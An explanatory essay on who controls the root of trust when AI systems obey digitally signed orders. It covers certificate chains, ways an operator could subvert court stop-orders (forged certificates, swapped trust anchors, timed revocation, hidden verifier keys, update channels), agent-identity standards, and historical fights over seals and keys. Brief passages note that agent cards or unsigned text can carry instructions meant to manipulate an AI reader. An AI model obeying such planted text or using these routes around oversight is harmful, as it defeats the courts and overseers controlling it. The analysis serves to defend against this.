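# Who controls the root of trust when AI systems obey signed orders

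## How a signed order reaches an AI system, and where control can be taken

Under signed authorisation, a computer system acts on an order only if the order carries a valid digital signature from an institution that the system recognises. Phones already install only the software updates that their makers have signed. An AI system could likewise refuse to start, stop or change a task until a court, a ministry or a regulator has signed the order. This would prevent a stranger from giving it orders. But every signature check ultimately depends on something that the system accepts without a check, whether a key, a list or a piece of software, which engineers call the root of trust. Whoever controls it decides which orders the system accepts, and so gains power over the system without having to own it.

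### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on two linked keys, in effect very long numbers, which a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key sk secret and publishes the public key pk. To sign a message m, the owner computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns "accept" or "reject". In practice the signing software first reduces the message to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs that. If someone changes even a comma in the message, the hash changes and Verify returns "reject".

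Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. This must hold even when the attacker has the public key and has obtained genuine signatures on as many messages of the attacker's choosing as time allows. The definition assumes that the private key has stayed secret.

A public key is only a number, and nothing in it shows that it belongs to a court. A certificate is a short signed document in which a certificate authority (CA) declares that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, institution or website. Checking the CA's signature requires the CA's public key, which may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, ends this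 chain at a trusted public key called the trust anchor. The checking software traces every certificate back to a trust anchor but does not check the anchor itself, which somebody has installed. Browsers and operating systems carry a list of trust anchors called the root store. The keys, certificates, organisations and rules together make up a public-key infrastructure (PKI).

### A court order, step by step

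Suppose an interior ministry runs an AI system that matches faces from street cameras against a watch list. A court finds the surveillance unlawful and orders it to stop. The ministry's system accepts stop orders directly from courts if the signature is valid.

A state agency runs the national root authority, whose public key is stored in the system as its trust anchor. The root authority has issued an intermediate certificate to a judicial certificate office, which lets that office issue certificates to courts. The court has one of these certificates, along with a private key on a smart card in the registrar's safe. The registrar writes the order, including the name of the programme, the date and a serial number, then signs it and sends it with both certificates attached. The verifier, the software that decides whether the system accepts an order, then takes the following steps.

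1. It hashes the order and tests the signature against the public key in the court's certificate. A failure here means that someone altered the text or signed it with a different key.
2. It tests the signature on the court's certificate with the judicial certificate office's public key, and the signature on the office's certificate with the national root's public key.
3. It compares names and dates along the chain.
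4. It looks for revocation, that is, for a notice from the issuer that a certificate became invalid before its expiry date. Issuers publish signed lists of such certificates.
5. It confirms that the court's certificate covers orders of this kind, and that the serial number is new, so that nobody can replay last year's order.
6. It stops the programme.

The conditions on the chain come from the standard internet procedure for validating certificates, set out in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008). The trust anchor must have issued the first certificate, the holder of each certificate must have issued the next, the last certificate must be the one being validated, and every certificate must have been valid at the time in question. In the court's case, the chain has two certificates. The procedure takes the trust anchor as an input, so it can show that a chain leads to the anchor,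 but not that the anchor should be trusted.

A valid signature shows that someone with the court's private key signed this exact text. A lawful order also requires a court with jurisdiction, a proper procedure and a judge acting without coercion.

### Five points of control

The ministry would rather keep its programme. It has five places to interfere, and none of them calls for breaking any cryptography.

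*Issuing certificates.* Whoever controls the judicial certificate office can certify a new key in the court's name and use it to forge an order, such as one lifting the ban. Intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained false certificates for websites this way in 2011.

*Choosing the trust anchors.* If the ministry controls the list of trusted roots, it can add a second root for a false court with its own certificate office, and the system will accept that court's correctly signed rulings. The ministry can also delete the genuine root, and the system will then reject every order from a real court.

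An official who can revoke certificates can stop AI systems from accepting a real court's order by revoking the court's certificate on the morning of the judgment. The same official can let a stolen key keep working by declining to revoke its certificate.

The programmers who write the verifier decide what counts as a valid order. They could require the minister's countersignature on a stop order, or leave in a hidden key that passes every test.

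*Updating the verifier.* New code, settings and model weights reach the system through an update channel. Whoever controls that channel can change which orders count as valid, even after the system has been inspected. One update can replace the list of anchors, switch off the revocation check or remove the verifier.

Whoever controls updates can do nearly everything that the other four powers allow, at least on the machines that take the update. Control of revocation is narrower, because it cannot be used to produce an order that the court never gave, but it may be all that the ministry needs.

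That is partly because of what the verifier does when it cannot reach the revocation list. It can fail closed and refuse the order, or fail open and accept it. Failing closed leaves the cameras running, even though engineers usually consider it the cautious choice, so it benefits a ministry that can cut the connection. If the verifier fails open, a thief with the court's revoked key can cut the same connection and have a forged order accepted. A different design would let the programme run only while the court keeps renewing a signed permission. Preventing the court from renewing it would then stop the surveillance instead of protecting it.

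A mathematical proof of security does not remove any of the five points where control can be taken. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a gate outside the AI model that lets an action through only if a signed instruction covers it. The paper proves that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate, as long as the signature scheme is unforgeable and nobody can find two texts with the same hash. The result is strong against outsiders, but it does not cover an attacker who holds the signing key or maintains the gate.

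### Signed authority for AI agents in 2026

AI agents are programs built around a language model that use other software to do things like send mail, query databases and pay bills. Work on their identity has grown quickly, but most of it concerns the credentials an agent uses to gain access to a service. In the court's case, the giver of the order has to prove its identity to the AI system instead. The existing work supplies many of the parts needed for this but doesn't solve the problem.

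Some companies use certificates to identify their AI agents. The survey *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running program a short-lived certificate or token after software on the same machine has checked the program's properties. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE and related standards in production. Such a certificate identifies the running process but gives no assurance about the model's instructions or its next action. The survey reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

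Delegated access tokens are more common. They mostly follow OAuth, the standard used when a website asks permission to read someone's calendar. If the user consents, the website receives a token that gives access only to the calendar. A newer variant names both the user and the agent in the token, so that a service can tell who is acting for whom. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, judged that OAuth works well for agents inside a single organisation's domain but may fall short when they cross into another or work long after the user has left. The hard case is a chain in which one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third. Each step should narrow the permission, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along the way verify that it had. In the IETF draft with the fullest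 plan for agent authentication, the security section was still a placeholder.

Practice on the open internet is less rigorous. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the most widely used way to connect models to outside tools. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers and recorded how each checked its callers.

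| Check on the caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, which makes the headline number less alarming, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Only 119 of the OAuth servers could be tested from end to end, and all 119 had at least one flaw.

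Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, is closer to the certificates in the court example. An agent publishes a "card" describing its skills, which the publisher may sign. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Signing is optional, and they point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or text written to manipulate the agent that reads it. As in the court example, the signature establishes only where the text came from.

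Standards bodies are still working out how AI agents should prove their identity and authority. In February 2026 a consultation paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked how to issue, update and revoke keys for agents, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. In August NIST's *Back to the Future* described people giving agents their own passwords, and developers giving agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who copies them. In October NIST published ten design principles and conceded that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every one, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST's demonstration project was still being planned in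 November, according to the conference notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Some governments already use AI agents to deliver services. Abu Dhabi has a live service that renews trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine has one that issues income certificates through a chat window. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* covers a World Bank assessment from the same month of what state infrastructure can confirm about such agents. The World Bank rated the ability to authenticate the person who approves an action as "strong", and the ability to confirm that the action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

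### Orders as plain text

Today's models mostly receive their instructions as unsigned text. A password or access key may protect the channel, but the instructions then join everything else the model reads in a single stream. *A2AS* (2025) claims that all agents process outside inputs without verifying their integrity or authenticity. The paper is arguing for its own remedy, so "all" may be an overstatement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, likewise describes agents that plan from text in which instructions and outside observations are mixed. If the ministry's system worked like this, the court's order would reach it as unsigned text, in the same form as a clerk's note saying that the court had changed its mind.

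Some AI services use signatures for another purpose, to recognise their own models' output when a customer's software sends it back. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that its Claude models produce, and Google does something similar for Gemini. Each provider both makes and checks its own signatures, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify where such output came from.

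Signed instructions exist mainly as proposals. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) would attach to each prompt an identifier, a link to the prompt it derives from, a policy and a signature. A derived prompt could add restrictions but never relax them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would have a human sign a limited mandate for each agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the underlying requirement that, whenever an input works as an instruction, each of its sources must belong to a set of authenticated sources, S_auth. For the ministry's system, deciding who belongs to S_auth is the same decision as choosing the trust anchors.

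The public record contains no case of anyone capturing a government's AI system through its signing keys, but hardly anyone has built a system that could be captured that way, so the lack of cases doesn't show that capture would be difficult. The evidence has to come from places where people have already fought over the same five powers: the history of state seals and of governments with rival claimants, forensic reports on certificate authorities, the rules and statutes that assign control of keys, records of revoked certificates and withdrawn services, and incident reports and court files on software updates. All of it concerns older technology, and the seals involve no cryptography. Experiments on AI models address the narrower question of whether a model takes account of the source of an order. The evidence on designs that might divide or remove the final point of control is limited to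 prototypes, a few related systems already in use, and theory.

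## Historical cases: state seals and company chops

Long before digital signatures existed, governments used seals to let officials check where an order came from. England's Great Seal was an engraved metal mould that pressed the sovereign's image into wax. Election writs and major grants of land or office needed this seal to take legal effect, so a sheriff far from court could act on a document without knowing the sender personally. Chinese companies still rely on a similar object, a carved stamp known in English as a chop. In both cases, the person with custody (physical possession of the seal) may not be the person with the mandate (the legal right to use it), as when a dismissed director keeps the company's chop.

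### Two Great Seals

In May 1642 King Charles I was at York, close to war with Parliament. The Great Seal was still near Parliament at Westminster, in the care of the Lord Keeper, Edward, Lord Littleton. On 17 May the House of Lords learned that the King had told Littleton to issue writs moving the next law term to York. The Lords voted the move illegal and ordered him not to issue the writs. Five days later, by Parliament's account, Littleton secretly sent the seal to the King and left to join him.

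Parliament still held the capital, but it could no longer seal anything. In April 1643 it passed an ordinance (listed by British History Online) to stop the judges from going to Oxford, where the King now had his court, to hold the term there. By October the Lords were complaining of "a general Stop and Denial of Justice" (*House of Lords Journal Volume 6*, British History Online). The King's side was also refusing writs for by-elections, so the Commons could not replace members who had died or defected. The Lords had reason to exaggerate, because they were arguing for a remedy they had already chosen. Still, the complaint about by-elections shows why custody of the seal mattered, since the King could keep seats in the Commons empty by leaving it unused.

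Parliament's remedy was a second seal. The barrister William Prynne had defended the plan in a tract that September, arguing that Parliament could make up for the wilful absence of the old one. On 17 October the Commons resolved to invalidate everything done under the King's seal since its removal, as British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 3* records. The ordinance that both Houses passed on 10 November voided only some acts from the previous eighteen months, according to its text in British History Online's *Ordinance for making a New Great Seal, and for annulling the King's* (1911). These included commissions to raise troops against Parliament, honours for people who had paid for the King's war, and anything else contrary to the proceedings of either House. A routine grant that had gone through the proper court could stand. The ordinance also voided all future acts under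 any seal but the new one, whatever the document contained.

Parliament gave the new seal to six commissioners, two from the Lords and four from the Commons. Any three could use it, provided each House had a member present. Parliament evidently did not want one man to be able to carry the seal off again, as Littleton had.

The King answered from Oxford on 24 November with *A Proclamation touching the Counterfeit Great seal* (1643). Counterfeiting the Great Seal had been high treason since a statute of Edward III, and he forbade every judge, sheriff and clerk to obey anything that passed under Parliament's version. Parliament had declared that anyone who used the King's seal from then on was a public enemy. The King also complained that the new seal imitated his own. If he was right, an official could learn very little by examining the wax and had to decide for himself which government was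 entitled to a seal. Both sides tried to influence that decision. The King printed Parliament's ordinance together with his reply, as *The declaration and ordinance of the Lords & Commons* (1643), and ordered the clergy to read both aloud in every church.

Armies settled the matter in 1646, when Oxford surrendered and Parliament had the King's seal broken up. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the ordinances of the war years counted as void because no king had assented to them, but Parliament passed an act confirming court judgments from the intervening years. Once again, lawyers judged the old documents by their substance, not by the seal alone.

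### The seal in the Thames

James II went further than his father and got rid of the seal altogether. In the early hours of 11 December 1688, as William of Orange's army approached London, he fled towards France and dropped the Great Seal into the Thames on the way. He had already burned the writs for a new Parliament that he still held. He presumably thought that nobody could lawfully summon a Parliament without a king or a seal, a view that had some basis in law.

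James II delayed his opponents by a few weeks when he threw the Great Seal into the Thames in December 1688. A group of peers met in London the same day and began giving orders to keep the peace. At the end of the month, peers and former members of the Commons asked William to run the government and call elections. He called them by circular letter, which was not a legal substitute for sealed writs, but the constituencies voted anyway. The elected assembly, known as the Convention, met on 22 January 1689 and offered the crown to William and his wife Mary in February. It then passed an act declaring itself a true Parliament despite the missing writs, and William and Mary had a new seal made.

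Charles's seal had hampered Parliament for a year and a half because many people still thought a document needed it. By the winter of 1688, nearly everyone whose cooperation mattered was willing to act without a seal. A machine that opened the polls only on a writ under the old seal would have rejected William's letters, however many people agreed with them.

### What a chop can do in Chinese law

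A Chinese company acts through its legal representative as well as its seals. The law firm CMS sets out the rules in *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part*, a guide to the country's contract law. Every company has exactly one legal representative, the only person whom statute empowers to act for it, and the local authorities keep a register of who that is. If the representative exceeds the limits the company has set, the contract still binds the company unless the other side knew or should have known that the representative had exceeded those limits. Every company must also have a general seal and a finance seal. In practice, other staff very often conclude contracts with a seal alone.

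In conference minutes of November 2019, reproduced by the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission, China's Supreme People's Court told judges to look mainly at whether the person stamping a contract had authority at that moment. If so, the company is bound even when the chop was fake or did not match the one on file. The court was responding to companies that deliberately had two or more sets of chops cut, and to legal representatives who had chops made privately. The company would stamp a contract with an unregistered or fake chop and later disown it. Press accounts tend to make the chop's power sound absolute. TechNode's *Ousted Dangdang co-founder breaks into HQ in attempted coup* (2020), for instance, describes any stamped document as legally effective and binding.

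The minutes are guidance that judges cannot cite as a legal basis, though a binding interpretation from December 2023 also covers company seals. Unlike a court, a signature check would reject an order from a rightful representative who used the wrong key and accept one from an impostor who used the right key.

### Arm China

Arm China is the joint venture that sells the British company Arm's chip designs in China. Arm owned 47.3% of it and the Chinese investment firm Hopu owned 36%, according to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*. On 4 June 2020, the board voted to remove Allen Wu, the chairman and chief executive. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century*, an openly partisan newsletter article, puts the vote at 7–1. Arm and Hopu accused Wu of conflicts of interest, including setting up an investment fund without the board's knowledge. Wu denied wrongdoing.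 Arm China, still under his control, replied that the meeting had not been properly convened, as Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says* reported on 10 June.

Wu stayed, and Arm complained in a statement, quoted by Che in the *South China Morning Post*, that he would not hand over the chop. The chop let him keep signing for the company. According to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*, he tried to dismiss the executives the board had chosen to replace him and reportedly posted his own guards at the Shanghai office to keep Arm's and Hopu's people out.

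Wu had official registration as well as the chop, though retellings often attribute all this to the chop alone. Caixin's *SoftBank's Arm Ltd Says China CEO Fired for Serious Irregularities* (2020) reported that the business register still listed him as legal representative six days after the vote. A supplier or official who checked the register would have found his name there too. The board had a resolution whose validity Wu disputed. For almost two years, Wu both held the chop and was the legal representative on record, so the case is weaker evidence for the power of a stamp alone than its reputation suggests.

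The dispute ended with a change to the official register. On 29 April 2022 Arm (2022) and its fellow shareholders announced that the board had unanimously appointed Renchen Liu and Eric Chen as co-chief executives, and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered Liu as legal representative. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* cites an Arm spokesperson as saying that the relevant agency had also issued Liu a new chop and business licence. (The article also credits a court, which does not fit the spokesperson's account.) Arm China, siding with Wu, then alleged flaws in how the documents had been changed, as International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO* reported, and published a letter supporting him, apparently signed by 430 employees. Wu had kept the old chop from the board for nearly 23 months, but he couldn't stop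 the agency from issuing a new one.

### Dangdang

The dispute at the online bookseller Dangdang comes closer to testing custody of the seals alone. Li Guoqing had founded the company with his wife, Yu Yu (Peggy Yu), who was running it by 2020 while the two fought over their divorce. On the morning of 26 April that year, Li and a handful of companions took nearly 50 company and financial seals from the Beijing headquarters. He posted a notice saying that a shareholders' meeting two days earlier had made him chairman and removed Yu as legal representative, as 21英语网's *一天之内,李国庆和当当网到底“贡献”了多少热搜?* (2020) recounts.

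Li claimed the backing of more than half the shares. Pandaily's *Dangdang's Vice President Reveals Company's Post-Privatization Ownership Structure* gives Yu 52.23%, Li 22.38% and their children 18.65%, with each parent holding half of the children's shares. That gave Li about 32%, or 38% if every remaining shareholder supported him. To reach a majority, about 53%, he also needed the couple's own shares to be split equally as marital property. That split was for a divorce court to decide, and possession of the seals had no bearing on it.

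Dangdang reported the seizure to the police the same day and declared the seals, and any contract stamped with them, invalid with immediate effect, according to Sixth Tone's *Power Grab for Company Seals Lands Co-Founder in Controversy*. Li could still announce that he had taken over and invite business partners to deal with him, but Yu kept control of the company. On 7 July Li tried again. His group forced open locked cabinets and took company materials, by the company's account in Caixin's *Former Amazon of China Finds New Role* (2020); Li denied that there had been any physical conflict. This time the police detained him and three others, as Yicai Global's *Police Detains Dangdang Founder as Marriage Law Mixes With Corporate Law* reported. A week later the company had its seals and files back and had "fully resumed normal operations", according to Zhang (2020), in *Seals, Files Seized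 by Founder of 'China's Amazon' Are Restored, Dangdang Says*. The wording suggests that the loss had disrupted the business, even though Li's authority was in doubt from the start. No court ruling on the seals is on record.

### Looking behind the mark

Whoever holds a seal prevails for as long as the people who receive orders check the seal but not whether its holder has the authority to give them. How long that lasts varies greatly. At Dangdang, the company disowned its seals within hours, and a bank clerk who had read the news could refuse a payment order bearing a genuine stamp without any change to the stamp or the bank's procedures.

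A person might know from the news that an official has been dismissed, but a program that checks only signatures would not detect it. Suppose the court registrar in the face-matching example loses her post but keeps the smart card and its PIN. The ministry's system will accept her orders until someone with the power to revoke her certificate does so. Engineers could make the system also check an official register of office-holders, which would catch the dismissed registrar but make the register part of the root of trust. By the end of the Arm China dispute, the argument had likewise moved from the stamp to the registry entry.

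There is a case for the program's rigidity, because a signature check can't be bribed or frightened into refusing a valid order, as a clerk free to question it can. The officials of 1643 who questioned the authority behind the seal were not neutral, and their answer probably depended a good deal on whose soldiers were nearby. Anyone designing a system that obeys signed orders has to decide whether wrongly obeying an order is worse than wrongly refusing one. The answer depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone, since Parliament could annul a land grant years later but nobody can annul an arrest already made because of a face match.

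Digital keys also make custody harder to restore. In 2025 the Taipei District Court (case 113年度訴字第7038號) ordered a company's former chairman to return the registered chop and the electronic key to the company's account on Taiwan's public disclosure site, both of which she had kept after shareholders replaced the board. Taiwanese law is separate from the mainland's, but the court treated both chop and key as property that goes with the office. Dangdang noticed its empty safes at once and could count the seals when they came back, whereas a key can be copied without removing the original, and returning it does not rule out other copies.

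The usual remedy is to replace the key, as the English replaced their seal in 1689. That worked because enough people agreed to honour the new seal. An AI system will accept a new key only after whoever controls its trust anchors or its update channel has installed it. If that party sides with the old key-holder, the system will not accept the new key, even if everyone else does.

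## Historical cases: who holds the keys when a government changes or is disputed

A new government has to take over the passwords, signing cards and bank mandates the state uses to give orders. Outgoing officials usually hand them over without dispute. But if two groups claim to be the government, each appoints its own officials, and anyone who receives their orders has to decide whose to obey. This problem has arisen repeatedly with central banks, because they keep much of their money abroad and move it by sending authenticated messages to foreign banks.

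### Libya's central bank

Rival factions have divided Libya since 2014. The central bank in Tripoli manages the country's oil revenue and pays public employees (The National, 2024), so whoever runs it can keep either side solvent. On 18 August 2024 the Presidential Council, which serves as head of state in Tripoli, announced that it was replacing Sadiq al-Kabir, the bank's governor since 2011. It relied on a 2018 vote by the eastern-based parliament. The parliament's speaker replied that the Council had no authority over the bank (United Nations, 2024). The Council's nominee turned the job down four days later, citing the lack of consensus, and the Council appointed an acting governor instead.

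After kidnappers seized and released the head of the bank's IT department, Kabir met his managers on 19 August to discuss restoring the computer systems, according to a notice from the Central Bank of Libya (2024). On 25 August the Council's handover committee arrived at headquarters to find the staff gone, key operations shut down and the doors closed, so it forced its way in, according to Libya Security Monitor's *PC-appointed board takes over CBL HQ amid condemnations* (2024). Kabir had already left the country. The new team then discovered that it lacked the passwords to keep payments flowing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by BitKE's *Governor and Officials of the Central Bank of Libya Flee Country*.

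Within weeks the new board apparently controlled Libya's internal payments system. Kabir, the ousted central banker, conceded this from Istanbul on 12 September, but said that more than 30 major foreign institutions had suspended all transactions, as Reuters' *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024) reported. He had reason to exaggerate, and on 30 August the US State Department had mentioned only "some banks", according to Menas' *Escalating CBL crisis disrupts Libya's financial stability*. But the United Nations' finding was close to his account: the international banking system had largely halted transactions with Libya. A working password could not fix this, because the foreign banks doubted whether the people sending the messages had any right to send them.

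The eastern authorities meanwhile stopped oil production and exports. Exports fell to about 194,000 barrels a day by early September, and the United Nations put the loss from the disruption at roughly $1.4 billion. On 26 September, UN mediators got delegates from the parliament and a second chamber, the High Council of State, to agree on a new governor, Naji Issa, who had been one of the bank's directors. He took office on 1 October.

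The foreign banks had refused to recognise the Council's board, but they did not choose its replacement. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* on Libya (2024) concluded that nobody could have finalised Issa's nomination without the consent of the Tripoli militias and the eastern army. The militia that guarded the bank had at first protected Kabir, but it became isolated from the other armed groups and let him be removed to repair its relations with them.

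A 2015 political agreement already required Libya's two chambers to consult and reach consensus on a governor. It gave the mediators terms for a settlement, but did not stop the Council from acting alone or the committee from breaking in. IMF staff said afterwards that Libya needed "a more orderly process for leadership transition", The National reported.

### Reserves in New York and gold in London

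Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and installed its own central bank governor. Three days later, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York received an instruction in the name of Myanmar's central bank to move about $1 billion out of that bank's account. The message probably looked authentic, since the generals controlled the bank that sent it. The New York Fed's safeguards delayed the transfer, and US officials stalled until President Biden signed an executive order on 10 February that gave them legal grounds to block the money indefinitely. Journalists reported the attempt a month later, citing anonymous sources familiar with it.

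A 1941 amendment to the Federal Reserve Act sets out a procedure for deciding who may give orders on a foreign state's account at an American bank. The state's accredited representative in the United States names a person with authority over the property. If the Secretary of State accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank, the bank can pay on the person's order without being made to pay again later. This resembles a chain of certificates with the Secretary of State as the trust anchor, because the representative's word counts only if the Secretary recognises the representative.

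In January 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this procedure for Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's parliament, who had declared himself interim president that month. Nicolás Maduro still commanded the army, the ministries in Caracas, and the people who knew the central bank's passwords.

The same dispute went to court in London. The Bank of England held about $1.95 billion of gold for Venezuela's central bank, which by then had two boards, one appointed by Maduro and one by Guaidó. Each claimed the sole right to give instructions about the gold. The British government had announced on 4 February 2019 that it recognised Guaidó as interim president. In October 2020 the Court of Appeal thought this might still allow Maduro to be treated as president in fact, since Britain had kept diplomatic relations with his government. The Supreme Court rejected that reading on 20 December 2021.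 It applied what lawyers call the one-voice principle, under which judges must accept the executive's statement of whom it recognises as head of state and may not examine for themselves who actually governs.

Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's appointments to the board, so the English courts had to decide whether to recognise its judgments. The High Court refused to recognise them in July 2022, which left Guaidó's board with the better claim. Five months later, the opposition legislators who had supported Guaidó voted to dissolve his interim government. The gold was still in the vault when the Court of Appeal dismissed the Maduro board's appeal in June 2023.

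Britain's recognition of Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president kept the country's gold from the government that ran its ministries, just as a US executive order kept Myanmar's dollars from its generals. That recognition, which rested on a statement by the British foreign secretary, also gave legal control of the gold to Guaidó, who never governed Venezuela.

### National domains in Yemen and Afghanistan

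Recognition by foreign governments has mattered much less for national internet domains, such as .ye for Yemen. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the list of who manages each one, and the world's computers follow that list. IANA is part of ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates domain names. A 1994 policy by the internet pioneer Jon Postel uses an international standard to determine what counts as a country, so that IANA doesn't have to decide. Under the policy, IANA should also hear from both the old and new managers that they agree before it transfers a domain. Later guidance allows IANA to remove a manager for serious misconduct, but by default a manager who refuses to leave stays.

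The Houthi movement took Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in September 2014, which gave it control of TeleYemen, the listed manager of the .ye domain, and YemenNet, the country's main internet provider. Almost every other state recognised the rival government, which moved to Aden, but that government did not gain control of either the domain or the network. In June 2018 it opened its own provider, AdenNet. It could not set up its own .ye domain in the same way, because IANA's list has a single entry for .ye.

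When the Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank held in New York, so the Taliban could not use it. They did gain control of the .af domain, because it belonged to the communications ministry, which they took over. IANA's list of domain managers did not need to change. In February 2024 the ministry suspended queer.af, the address of a small social network for gay and transgender users. Lack of recognition stopped the Taliban only where a foreign institution made the check and had a government to consult, and no such institution checked the ministry's orders about .af names.

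### How the internet's root key changes hands

The custodians of the domain-name system's root key publish how each key succeeds the last. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers so that nobody can alter them undetected. The signatures lead back to a single trust anchor, the root's key-signing key (KSK). Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store its public half.

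ICANN keeps the private half of the KSK in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign on request and should never release the key in readable form. The modules sit in safes at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes how they use the KSK to sign the working keys for a three-month period. The American company Verisign then uses these working keys to sign the root's contents day to day.

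Each site has seven volunteers, who each carry the physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card. At least three of the seven must take part before a module will sign. Seven more volunteers hold recovery shares, parts of the secret protecting the KSK's encrypted backup. If the equipment at both sites failed, five of these seven could together restore the KSK. ICANN streams every ceremony live and publishes its script. The volunteers also change, and IANA lists two new share holders in April 2024 and replacements for four of the smart-card volunteers between October 2024 and November 2025.

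In 2020 the pandemic kept the outside volunteers at home, so some sent ICANN their deposit-box keys and watched remotely while staff did the work. In the same ceremony, the staff signed enough working keys for nine months to avoid meeting again soon. The volunteers' control that day depended on watching, though nobody has suggested that ICANN abused this.

Resolvers trust a new KSK because they trust the old one, according to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. ICANN adds the new public key to the root's published set of keys and signs that set with the current KSK. A resolver that sees the new key waits 30 days and, if the key is still there, adds it to its trust anchors. The wait gives the rightful owner time to intervene if a thief has used a stolen KSK to introduce a false successor. Later ICANN starts signing with the new key, and finally it revokes the old one.

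ICANN first planned to change the key in October 2017. It called off the change about two weeks beforehand, after new data suggested that too many resolvers had not picked up the new key. It made the change on 11 October 2018, with few reported problems. ICANN says it planned to repeat this every three years, but the next change came eight years later. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and ICANN then abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because, according to the NOG.fi slides, its security modules had reached the end of their life. It moved to new modules and generated another key in April 2024.

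That key entered the root on 11 January 2025. In May 2026 ICANN (2026) confirmed 11 October as the date of the change and warned that resolvers without the new key might stop finding addresses. These resolvers fail closed, so a missed update would cut off their users. By July, ICANN had counted the new key in more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors, but its count does not cover resolvers that do not report.

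The change took place on schedule, at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, though some systems had reportedly been affected and ICANN was still assessing the effects. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's national domain, relays the announcement without giving the number of affected systems. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, delete it that April, and generate the next one a day later.

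ICANN also consults the public before it changes the rules. Its proposal to switch the root to a different signature algorithm drew 12 submissions in early 2026. Some objected that it set no criteria for when ICANN could move the dates, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Without such criteria, ICANN would have some discretion over the timetable even after publishing it.

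Both changes went well partly because the same organisation held the old key and the new one. If ICANN lost the old key, or someone stole it, resolvers would have no signature to check the new one against. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* notes that software makers already ship the root's trust anchors with their regular updates, so those updates would be the fallback, and the software makers would choose the key. The procedure also doesn't cover a dispute over ICANN itself. If two boards each claimed to run it and called rival ceremonies, the volunteers would have to decide which one to attend, and a California court would probably have to decide which board was legitimate.

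### Two cabinets and one camera network

Suppose both sides claim victory in an election in the country with the face-matching cameras. Each forms a cabinet, which appoints its own director of the agency that holds the national root key. If the outgoing director cooperates, the handover can follow the internet's example. She signs the successor's public key with the old private key, and the ministry's system accepts the new key after a waiting period.

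If she instead leaves the country with the smart cards, as Kabir reportedly left with the central bank's codes, the courts can still stop the surveillance for a while, because their certificates remain valid. But nobody can renew the certificates or sign a new revocation list for the judicial certificate office. Once these expire, a verifier that fails closed will reject every stop order, and the cameras will keep running.

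The country could set a rule for this in advance. For example, the system might accept a new root key if five of seven judges, legislators and election officials sign it, with or without the director. Libya's rule about its two chambers failed to restrain anyone because each side could claim that the law supported it. Such claims would not affect a program that counts signatures. But the rival cabinets would then have a strong reason to pressure the seven signatories, and the kidnapping in Tripoli shows how far that pressure can go.

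Without such a rule, control of the system depends largely on where the verifier runs. If the ministry rents the system from a foreign cloud company, that company has to decide which director's key to install. It would probably ask its own government, as the New York Fed did, and that government's foreign ministry would then decide whose courts can switch off the cameras. This could protect the public after a coup, but it could also help a claimant whom few of the country's citizens accept. If the servers are in the capital, the cabinet that holds the city can install its own trust anchor, whatever other governments think.

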